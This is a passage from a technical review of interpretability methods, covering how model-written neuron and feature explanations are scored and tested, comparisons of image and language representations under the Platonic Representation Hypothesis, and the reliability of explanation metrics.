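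Bills and colleagues did one test that changes the subject network's activations. In ablation scoring, they run GPT-2 XL on a text $x$ while replacing neuron $n$'s activations with the simulated ones, $s(x)$, and compare the resulting predictions of the next token with the original predictions $m(x)$. They do the same with the neuron held at its mean, $\mu$. In the form that Atkinson and Feucht give, the score is

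$$1 - \frac{\mathbb E_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)),\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb E_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu),\, m(x)\big)\big]},$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the tokens. If the mean shifts the predictions by 0.010 and the simulated activations shift them by 0.004, the score is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. A perfect simulation scores 1. Because ablation scoring is expensive, Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

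The ablation test gives more weight to activations that affect the output, but it doesn't test whether an explanation describes that effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. In either case, the explanation "full stops" would allow a perfect simulation, and so a perfect ablation score, without identifying which effect the neuron has.

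Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, this raised the average score from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for the adjusted directions. A high score is unsurprising because the procedure maximises it. The result shows that the layer contains directions that fit short explanations, but not that GPT-2 XL uses them.

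### Testing the most confident explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They read each one as a strict claim that the neuron activates on all the strings it describes and on nothing else.

For the "all" part, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. For the "nothing else" part, the researchers searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the explanation. More than 95 per cent of the sentences were valid in a manual check.

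Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so about a third of the strings that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the strings that activated it did not fit the explanation. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 when explanations were paired with the right neurons and 0.00 when they were paired with random ones. The explanations therefore contain information about the neurons, but far less than one would expect from a score of 0.8.

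Huang and colleagues show how an explanation can score well and still be half wrong. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The score used five top excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts contain "2000", so the mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in a random excerpt. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is $1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5$ per cent. In the other 99.5 per cent of cases, the explanation could get a perfect score.

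Some of the real errors suggest a better explanation. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed days that did not follow "on". Another, explained as small or minor changes, activated just as strongly on words like "major" and "substantial". More often, the additional strings formed a coherent group unrelated to the explanation.

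Huang and colleagues' test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues wrote their explanations for the strongest activations. A higher cut-off would probably have improved recall, but it could not have improved precision, because fewer of the strings that fit an explanation would then count as activating the neuron.

The vague wording of the explanations also caused problems. More than 30 per cent of those in the full dataset contain "related to", and it is hard to tell whether "pizza and related food items" includes cheese or pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

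### Swapping activations between prompts

In their other test, Huang and colleagues asked whether the neurons affect GPT-2 XL's behaviour as the explanations imply. They used tasks that the model performs perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation on that prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

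Let $b$ be the first prompt, $s$ the second, and $z$ the neuron's activation on $s$. If $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is the model's state on $b$ with neuron $a$ set to $z$, and $\tau$ reads the answer from that state, the explanation predicts

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big).$$

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron did this, so they swapped groups of neurons, using 256 pairs of prompts per task. The tasks covered numbers, verbs, places, people's names, expressions of time and plurals. They chose the neurons in a group using GPT-4's explanations and scores, at random, or by taking those whose activations best separated the relevant words from the other words in the prompts.

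On most tasks, the groups chosen with GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random groups. They had more effect than random groups on numbers, but still far less than the groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that best separated the relevant words accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So some neurons in these layers mattered for the tasks, but choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations mostly missed them. The comparison slightly favours selection by activation, which used the test prompts themselves.

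Other neurons may carry the same information, so a swap that has no effect is not conclusive. OpenAI had also said that the method does not cover a neuron's downstream effects. The test refutes the stronger claim that the explanations describe those effects, which someone who wanted to edit the model might well assume.

### From neurons to millions of learned features

Both sides of this debate suspected that single neurons were the wrong thing to explain. Researchers turned to the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a sum of a few directions. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied the explain-and-simulate scoring method of Bills and colleagues to these features. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports 16 million features for GPT-4.

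Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that human labels are impractical at this scale. At the speed and pay of MILAN's annotators, describing each of 16 million features once would take more than 130,000 hours and cost about $1.3 million. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that model-written explanations would cost between $160 and $3,400 per million features, depending on the model.

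Simulation was also expensive, so EleutherAI developed cheaper tests. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and several passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The combined results of the two tests had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores.

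EleutherAI found that model-written explanations were similar to human ones. This evidence is weaker than that from the earlier comparison, because only one researcher labelled features, only 35 were labelled, and people do not necessarily write explanations that do well on such tests. Atkinson and Feucht mention another 2023 study, in which model-written explanations of BERT features scored higher than human ones. That score also measured how well an explanation predicts activations.

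### Describing what a feature promotes

Some features are hard to explain from their inputs, whether a person or a model writes the explanation. EleutherAI describes one in the language model Pythia that activates on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. Its effect on the output is much clearer: it makes words such as "she", "her" and "herself" more likely.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to describe such effects. The first multiplies the feature's vector $v_f$, after the model's usual rescaling, by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary:

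$$\mathbf w = W_U\, \text{LayerNorm}(v_f).$$

The largest entries of $\mathbf w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. A language model is given the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a description. This calculation takes a single matrix multiplication but leaves out what later layers do with the feature. The second method includes their effects by setting the feature to a high value while the model under study processes 32 random prompts, and recording which tokens' scores change most.

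A feature's inputs and outputs can each supply a different part of its description. One feature activates mainly on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest "trade war" or "bidding war", which neither does alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 features for which both had passed their tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41 cases and complementary in 23. In another 23 the output-based one was more general, and in 13 they had no clear connection.

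The tests covered about 12,000 features and neurons in four models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. This test is lenient, since an irrelevant description could pass by luck up to half the time. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the subject network wrote short texts, then did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a one in three chance of guessing right.

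Descriptions based on activating inputs usually did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions usually did better on the output test, often by wide margins. The output-test result is partly what we would expect, since amplifying a feature to find which tokens it promotes is much like amplifying it for the test. Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence were best overall.

The best methods scored about 66 per cent on the output test for features of the residual stream, the model's main running vector, and 45 to 50 per cent for features of the layers that update it. If the judge guessed whenever it did not recognise the right texts, it recognised them in about half of the cases for residual-stream features and about a fifth for the others. Even the best descriptions therefore leave much of a feature's effect unexplained, although some failures may have occurred because amplifying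 the feature made the texts incoherent.

Output-based descriptions also helped find text that activates "dead" features, which had not activated on any text in a large dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote sentences and strings of tokens based on the descriptions. These activated 62 per cent of the dead features they tested in the residual stream, but only 9 per cent of those in the other layers. The result shows that the features can activate, but it is weak evidence that the descriptions are right, because the team tried up to 1,600 prompts per feature and counted any activation.

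### What the labels are good for

Chen recently measured how well explanations predict activations, using 49 sparse features from GPT-2 and new excerpts cut from web pages so that a token's position gave no clue to its activation. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right explanation, and 0.013 when given another feature's. The explanations clearly contain information about their own features, but a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11 per cent of the variation in a feature's activation. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, with GPT-4's original explanations, Jev scored 0.197. The two tests used different excerpts and explanations, so the difference in scores is only a rough guide to how much easier sparse features are to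 explain than neurons.

Chen also found that simple rules can beat language models on some standard tests without using the explanation, and cites earlier findings that features from networks with random weights score nearly as well as those from trained networks. A high score alone is therefore not very informative.

Labels of this quality can still be very useful for search. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles dates can search the labels of 16 million features for "year" and test the few hundred that come up, instead of reading through them all. If a label is wrong, the researcher loses only the time needed to reject it. EleutherAI recommends roughly this approach, using cheap labels to find relevant features and more expensive methods to study them. The audit of face neurons with MILAN worked the same way.

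The argument is much weaker when nobody does the second step. An engineer cannot use a label that predicts activations to work out what will happen if the feature is removed or amplified. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores are negatively correlated with a score based on interventions. Choosing the features with the highest input-based scores could therefore mean choosing those whose labels describe their effects worst. Someone studying how Pythia handles gender who searched only input-based labels could also miss the feature that promotes "she" and "her", because it is listed under function words and punctuation.

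## Comparing the geometry of image networks with the geometry of captions

A label describes one neuron or feature, but a layer may organise its inputs in ways that can't be seen from any single unit. Researchers can instead compare the whole layer with a set of captions by checking whether pictures with similar vectors in that layer also have captions with similar meanings.

### Turning two spaces into two lists

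An image network may represent a picture with 1,024 numbers and a language model may represent its caption with 4,096, and the entries in the two lists don't correspond. We can still compare the two models with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from brain research. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, RSA describes a representation by the distances between the responses to a set of stimuli. We can therefore check whether pictures that are close together in the image network have captions that are close together in the language model.

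Let $a_i$ be the network's vector for picture $i$, and $b_i$ the vector that a language model gives to its caption. For every pair of pictures, we calculate

$$u_{ij} = \cos(a_i, a_j), \qquad v_{ij} = \cos(b_i, b_j).$$

With $n$ pictures, both lists have $n(n-1)/2$ entries, whatever the lengths of the original vectors. The RSA score is the correlation between the lists. Here is a made-up example with four pictures, which have six pairs:

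| Pair of pictures | Network | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| dog on a beach, dog on grass | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| dog on a beach, empty beach | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| dog on a beach, kitchen | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dog on grass, empty beach | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| dog on grass, kitchen | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| empty beach, kitchen | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The means are 0.33 and 0.30. The products of the paired deviations from these means add up to 0.34. The squared deviations add up to 0.333 for the network and 0.44 for the captions, so the score is $0.34/\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.44} \approx 0.89$.

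To check whether this score could be luck, we can shuffle the captions among the pictures and repeat the calculation. There are 24 ways to assign four captions to four pictures, and their average score is zero. But one wrong assignment, which swaps the captions for the dog on grass and the empty beach, scores 0.91. The swap removes the main disagreement, which is that the network puts the dog on the beach closest to the empty beach, while the captions put it closest to the dog on grass. Since 2 of the 24 assignments score at least 0.89, four pictures are too few to rule out luck.

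Even when a score passes the shuffling test, the network may match the full captions only because both reflect which objects are in the pictures. If we ignore the captions and count how many of the labels "dog" and "beach" each pair of pictures shares, we get the list $(1,1,0,0,0,0)$. Its correlation with the network is 0.95, higher than that of the captions.

### Counting shared neighbours

RSA gives equal weight to every pair, and in a large collection most pairs have almost nothing in common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suggest that the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. They preferred to look only at each picture's closest neighbours. Let $\mathcal N_k^a(i)$ be the $k$ pictures nearest to picture $i$ in the network, and $\mathcal N_k^b(i)$ the $k$ pictures whose captions are nearest to its caption. The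 mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert \mathcal N_k^a(i) \cap \mathcal N_k^b(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

For the four pictures and $k = 1$, every picture except the dog on the beach has the same nearest neighbour in both spaces, so the score is 0.75. Unrelated spaces would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.33 here but about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures.

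### The claim that networks converge

Huh and colleagues argue that as networks improve, they converge on the same representation of the world, whether they learn from pictures or text. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of real objects.

Their theoretical argument starts from an idealised world in which pictures and text both record every event without losing information. Some networks learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best such network $f$ satisfies

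$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c,$$

where $P$ describes how often observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information that MILAN uses to choose its phrases, here applied to two observations. Recording events without loss leaves their probabilities unchanged, so a picture network and a text network would have the same inner products up to a constant. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions lose information and that this may limit how far the representations can agree.

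The test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The image networks included DINOv2 and others trained without captions, as well as versions of CLIP. The score for each pair of a language model and an image network was the highest found when comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other, using ten neighbours.

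The geometry of captions in a language model matched the geometry of images in an image network more closely when the language model was better at predicting web text or the image network was better. CLIP matched the language models more closely than networks trained without captions did, but the match weakened after CLIP was further trained on category names. In a separate experiment, a language model shortened long image descriptions to various lengths, and the longer, more detailed versions matched the image networks more closely.

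Still, the highest score for the Wikipedia pictures was about 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. The score is about 16 times the chance level but far from the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether it indicates strong or weak agreement.

### Shuffled pairings

Some scores that compare whole spaces are well above zero even for unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show this for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Huh and colleagues had also tried. CKA takes the two full tables of inner products, subtracts averages, and calculates the cosine between the tables. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to each other, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal, where each picture is paired with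 itself, and small ones elsewhere. This makes the tables look alike even if the vectors are unrelated. The effect grows with the ratio of entries per vector to number of pictures, which was as high as 8 in Gröger and colleagues' repetition of the 2024 experiment.

Choosing the best pair of layers also raises scores. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 possible pairs, so the best pair may score well by chance. Since more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, both effects could make scores falsely appear to rise with capability.

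Gröger and colleagues correct for them by shuffling the captions, using the same shuffle in every layer, and again keeping the highest score. After many shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score $s$ becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability. After the correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They concluded that networks converge on which pictures are neighbours, but found little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

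### Larger picture collections

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspect that even the agreement about neighbours is fairly superficial. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent, and many resemble it little but are included because the collection has nothing closer. They therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections, using DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA.

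| Neighbours counted | 1,024 pictures | 15 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The remaining agreement is tiny, though far above chance. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, an image network can match it to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car. Both matches are good, but they belong to different pictures, which lowers the agreement. Collection size cannot fully explain the drop, because pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement in the larger collections.

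When the neighbourhood always contained the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, the score hardly changed as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text share coarse structure, such as broad categories, but not fine structure. If so, the neighbours that survived the shuffling test would be part of this coarse structure.

They also used RSA on ImageNet pictures and long captions written by the language model Gemini. Two image networks from the same family scored about 0.95, and two from different families about 0.82. Scores between image networks and language models were only 51 to 58 per cent of those between image networks. When the researchers kept only the three main directions of variation in each space, the score between pictures and text was 0.75, but it fell to 0.55 as they added the others.

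They also found that, for pictures from a single category, the agreement between image networks and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement among image networks. This is a larger share than for the whole collection. We would expect a smaller share if all the disagreement lay in fine detail. However, the agreement among image networks also differs between the two cases, so the larger share doesn't show that image networks and language models agree more within categories.

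### What defenders of convergence reply

The link between ability and agreement with image networks depends partly on the captions. When Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, they found that newer language models no longer followed the 2024 trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 21 language models and several sets of captions. The correlation between agreement with DINOv3 and accuracy on a broad knowledge test was 0.46 for Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for long, detailed picture captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut these long captions to a tenth of their length, so clear visual content seems to matter more than length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with accuracy on a mathematics test.

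Herbst and colleagues also found higher absolute scores, above 0.3 for pictures with careful human captions. This was higher than the score between CLIP's own picture and text vectors, but well below the roughly 0.5 between two image networks or two language models. But they used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so their results don't contradict the finding that the fine structure differs.

Before these criticisms appeared, Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, had argued that "The endeavor of science is to find the universals". In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), he called cases of convergence more compelling than cases where it may be absent. Isola has since worked on a more practical test with Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), they asked whether geometry alone can match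 pictures with text, without any example pairs.

Their method sorts the picture vectors and the vectors of a separate set of captions into 30 clusters each. It then matches picture clusters to caption clusters so that the similarities among the picture clusters agree as closely as possible with those among the caption clusters. This rough match gives a rotation from one space to the other, which the method improves by alternately pairing individual vectors and recalculating the rotation. On average, the right caption ranked about 154th out of every 1,000, compared with 500th by chance and roughly first for CLIP. Because the method had no information about which pictures and captions belonged together, this result shows that the shared geometry is real enough to be useful, though Schnaus and colleagues accept that it is mainly coarse.

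Low scores may also reflect how language models are trained. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which networks trained separately on pictures and text learn the same representation up to a rotation. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained by a method suited to these conditions, scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model about 660 times as large trained to predict the next word. However, although the smaller network never saw images, it learned from text that accompanied images on the web, and this text was unusually likely to describe visible things.

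### Scene captions and brain recordings

The example with "dog" and "beach" showed how object labels alone could explain a match. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of this kind, using brain activity as a third representation to compare with captions and image networks. Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in an MRI scanner. The photographs came from COCO, a collection in which five people had captioned each picture. The language model MPNet turned each caption into a vector, and the researchers averaged the five vectors for each picture.

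Pictures with similar captions tended to produce similar activity in the higher visual areas of the brain. Doerig and colleagues then repeated the RSA with less information from the captions or labels:

- They recorded only which categories of object were present, either as a list of ones and zeros or as vectors for the category names.
- They gave MPNet only the nouns from the captions, or only the verbs.
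- They turned each word of a caption into a vector separately and averaged the results, so that no word could affect the meaning of another.

Full captions matched brain activity better than object categories or single words did in every higher visual region, so categories and words cannot account for the whole match. However, the people in the scanner had to remember whether they had seen each picture before, and they may have silently described the pictures to help them remember. If so, some of the match could come from language processing in the brain rather than from vision.

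Doerig and colleagues also trained image networks of identical design on the same 48,000 pictures, some to predict the caption vectors and others to predict the object categories. They then compared the networks with brain activity, which is a more independent test than a comparison with captions because the networks were not trained on it. Across the higher visual areas, the caption-trained networks matched brain activity better than the category-trained ones did. They also outperformed 13 existing image networks, although their advantage over one of the 13 was not significant in one of the three regions.

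### The language model and the caption writer

A match between visual representations and caption vectors depends on both the captions and the language model that produces the vectors. Doerig and colleagues used a version of MPNet that was trained further, partly on COCO captions, to give similar vectors to different captions of the same scene. Its geometry therefore partly reflects which sentences people wrote for the same picture. When Doerig and colleagues scrambled the words of the captions, the new vectors had an average correlation of 0.91 with the originals. A match with such vectors is therefore weak evidence that a visual representation distinguishes a dog chasing a child from a child chasing a dog.

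Shuffled pairings don't solve this problem, because they break the link between pictures and captions but leave the language model's structure intact. Doerig and colleagues got similar results with several other language models, so their results are less likely to be a quirk of MPNet, though similar models may share a bias. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) also uses people's judgements of similarity, which don't depend on a language model.

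The same issue affects the rise in scores with language model ability. Huh and colleagues compared one image network with a series of increasingly capable language models. The rising scores show that the text representations became more like the image network's. They don't show that the image network became more like human descriptions, because it stayed the same throughout.

Captions also leave things out. Suppose the person describing the dog on the beach had written only "a sunny beach". That caption's similarity to the other dog caption might fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and its similarity to the empty beach caption might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The RSA score would then fall from 0.89 to 0.79, even though the network had not changed. Doerig and colleagues say that captions often omit the positions of objects, for example. They suggest that such omissions are why their caption-trained networks,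 which took the pictures as input, matched the brain better than the caption vectors did.

More complete descriptions can narrow the gap between pictures and text. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that machine-written captions often predicted brain activity better than the human captions used in earlier studies. But Koepke and colleagues found little further gain from lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words, so omissions explain only part of the gap.

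### Geometry and labels for single units

A geometric comparison can find structure that is spread across a layer. In AlexNet, a random rotation left most concepts without a matching unit, but it would not change an RSA or nearest-neighbour score, because rotation preserves the similarities between vectors. A layer could therefore group animals, vehicles and rooms much as captions do even if no single neuron matched any of those categories. Unlike separate labels for each unit, geometry can also show how concepts relate, for example whether dogs are closer to cats than to buses.

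However, a score for the whole space doesn't identify the property responsible for it. In the four-picture example, the score of 0.89 could reflect dogs, beaches or both. Labelling a single unit "dog" is a narrower claim, and a new picture of a dog that leaves the unit inactive would count against it. An engineer can also remove that unit to see whether the network stops recognising dogs. An RSA score doesn't identify a specific part to remove, and the network may not use every similarity that contributes to the score.

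## Testing the scores, the raters and the controls

Shuffling captions showed that two unrelated spaces can have a high similarity score. Researchers have run similar tests on the scores for single units, by corrupting a correct description and checking whether its score falls. They have also measured how often crowd workers make mistakes, and have run labelling methods on untrained networks.

### Spoiling a correct description

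In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores, most of which they found in 19 earlier evaluation methods. In some of these methods, crowd workers answer questions about photographs, and in others a language model predicts activations word by word. But every score is a function of the same two lists, the activations $a$ and the description vector $c$, so one can keep $a$ fixed, damage $c$, and see how all 18 scores change.

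The missing-labels test makes a description too narrow by deleting each of its labels with probability one half. The extra-labels test makes the description too broad. If the description applies to $m$ of $n$ inputs, the test adds a label to each of the other inputs with probability $m/(n-m)$, which doubles the number of labels on average.

The effect on recall and precision follows from counting. Let the unit be active on $s$ inputs, and let the description apply to $k$ of those. Recall is then $k/s$ and precision is $k/m$. Deleting half the labels halves both $k$ and $m$ on average, so

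$$\text{recall} = \frac{k/2}{s} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{s}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{k/2}{m/2} = \frac{k}{m}.$$

Precision stays the same. Doubling the labels adds $m$ new ones, and on average $m(s-k)/(n-m)$ of these fall on inputs that activate the unit. This gives

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{s}\left(k + \frac{m(s-k)}{n-m}\right), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{2m}\left(k + \frac{m(s-k)}{n-m}\right).$$

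Recall can't fall, because the term in brackets is never less than $k$. For a perfect description, $k = m = s$, so recall stays at 1 and precision drops to one half.

### Units that are active on one input in a thousand

Other scores work well for common concepts and fail for rare ones. Accuracy, for example, is the share of all inputs on which the unit and the description agree. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs and its description fits exactly those 100. The missing-labels test causes about 50 misses, which lowers accuracy from 1 to about $1 - 50/100{,}000 = 0.9995$. The extra-labels test causes about 100 false alarms, which lowers it to about $1 - 100/100{,}000 = 0.999$. Accuracy barely changes because nearly all the agreement comes from inputs that neither activate the unit nor fit the description. For a unit that is active on half the inputs, the same tests would lower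 accuracy by 0.25 and 0.5.

AUC compares a random input $i$ that activates the unit with a random input $j$ that doesn't:

$$\text{AUC} = P(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c_i = c_j).$$

Doubling the labels leaves every active input labelled and labels only about one inactive input in a thousand. The description therefore separates an active input from an inactive one 99.9 per cent of the time and ties otherwise, so AUC is $0.999 + 0.0005 = 0.9995$. Missing labels lower AUC much more. If half the active inputs lose their labels, they tie with the inactive ones, and AUC falls to $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$.

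The formulas give these values for the same unit:

| Score | Correct description | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Inverse AUC | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Inverse AUC swaps the two lists. Kopf and colleagues' score for generated pictures is of this kind, so it does not detect missing labels. One reason to accept this is that their comparison photographs may also show the concept without being labelled for it, and a good description would then do worse on a stricter score. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated inputs only to measure precision, measuring recall on existing data, and combining the two, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL.

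Scores with these weaknesses are still in use. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes 100 neurons of a language model, then has another model use each description to sort ten texts that activate the neuron from ten that don't. Accuracy on an even split is balanced accuracy, which has the same problem as AUC. If the concept is rare, a description twice as broad as it should be will still rarely match any of the ten texts that don't activate the neuron. The paper's large gap between sparse and ordinary networks (0.866 against 0.605) may well be real, but the score can't show whether the descriptions are too general.

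### Which scores pass

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on ideal units like the one above and on real units in vision and language models. They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1, then counted how often it fell by more than 0.001. A score had to fall by that much for more than 90 per cent of units to pass.

They also tried the scores on units whose function is known, such as the output neuron for "goldfish". They used each score to rate every pairing of a unit with a candidate label, then checked whether the correct pairings ranked highest. The measure was AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off varies, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. AUPRC is also one of the 18 scores.

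| Score | Fell with labels missing | Fell with labels doubled | Ranking of known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.877 |
| Cosine | 99% | 99% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.804 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.765 |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.722 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.672 |
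| Correlation, half the sample from top activations | 88% | 60% | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.085 |

The five scores at the top pass. F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$. Spearman correlation, which replaces values with ranks, does worst because most of the ranks go to inputs where the unit is almost inactive and the concept is absent. MILAN's mutual information formula passes only with some settings.

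Correlation drops from first place to near the bottom when half the sample consists of top activations, as in many of Bills and colleagues' scores for GPT-2 XL. This happens because, as with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001", the random half rarely contains an input that exposes the mistake. Here the random half held 25 inputs, which would include one of the example unit's surplus labels only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

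How much a weak score matters depends on the candidate labels. For an image classifier's 1,000 output neurons, recall ranked the correct labels almost perfectly (0.999) when the candidates were the 1,000 category names. When Oikarinen and colleagues added broader categories and units corresponding to them, recall's result fell to 0.083, while ordinary correlation's fell only to 0.940. Testing a score only on narrow labels would miss this failure.

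The scores that pass the tests also have problems. Cosine similarity depends on a unit's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation in one network lowered cosine similarity's ranking result from 0.90 to 0.04, although a later layer could cancel out that constant. Correlation is unaffected because it subtracts the mean. F1 and IoU pass on average, but in the output layer of a scene classifier they fell for only 57 per cent of units when labels were missing. One possible reason is the cut-off for counting a unit as active. If it leaves far fewer active inputs than the description has labels, IoU is close to $k/m$, which is precision. For hidden neurons, where nobody knows the right description, the researchers treated the label with the highest IoU as correct, which somewhat favours IoU.

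Oikarinen and colleagues repeated these tests with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. These categories may resemble real mistakes more closely than a random half of the dog pictures, which isn't a concept anyone would use. Individual percentages changed, some by a lot, but the scores that had passed the original tests passed again.

### Asking people about more than the top pictures

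The same group's study of crowd ratings, covered earlier with the vision neurons, applies this lesson to human raters. Most earlier studies asked raters only about the pictures that most activated a neuron. This in effect measures recall, so it can't show that a description is too broad.

Measuring correlation instead requires people to judge whether each picture in the whole collection fits the description. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that this costs about $600 for one description of one neuron, with three raters per picture. A small random sample would be cheaper but nearly useless. If 50 of 50,000 pictures show a ground beetle, a random sample of 90 has a 91 per cent chance of containing none, in which case the description vector is all zeros and the correlation is undefined.

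Importance sampling solves this by choosing informative pictures more often and then giving them less weight. The correlation is the average of $h(x)$, the product of the standardised activation and the standardised description value for picture $x$. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of drawing $x$ in a uniform sample and $q(x)$ its probability under some other rule. Then

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[h(x)\big] = \mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right].$$

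If the new rule makes a picture 200 times as likely to be sampled, that picture counts 1/200 as much. Top-and-random sampling also favours strong activations but doesn't correct for this, so it distorts the result.

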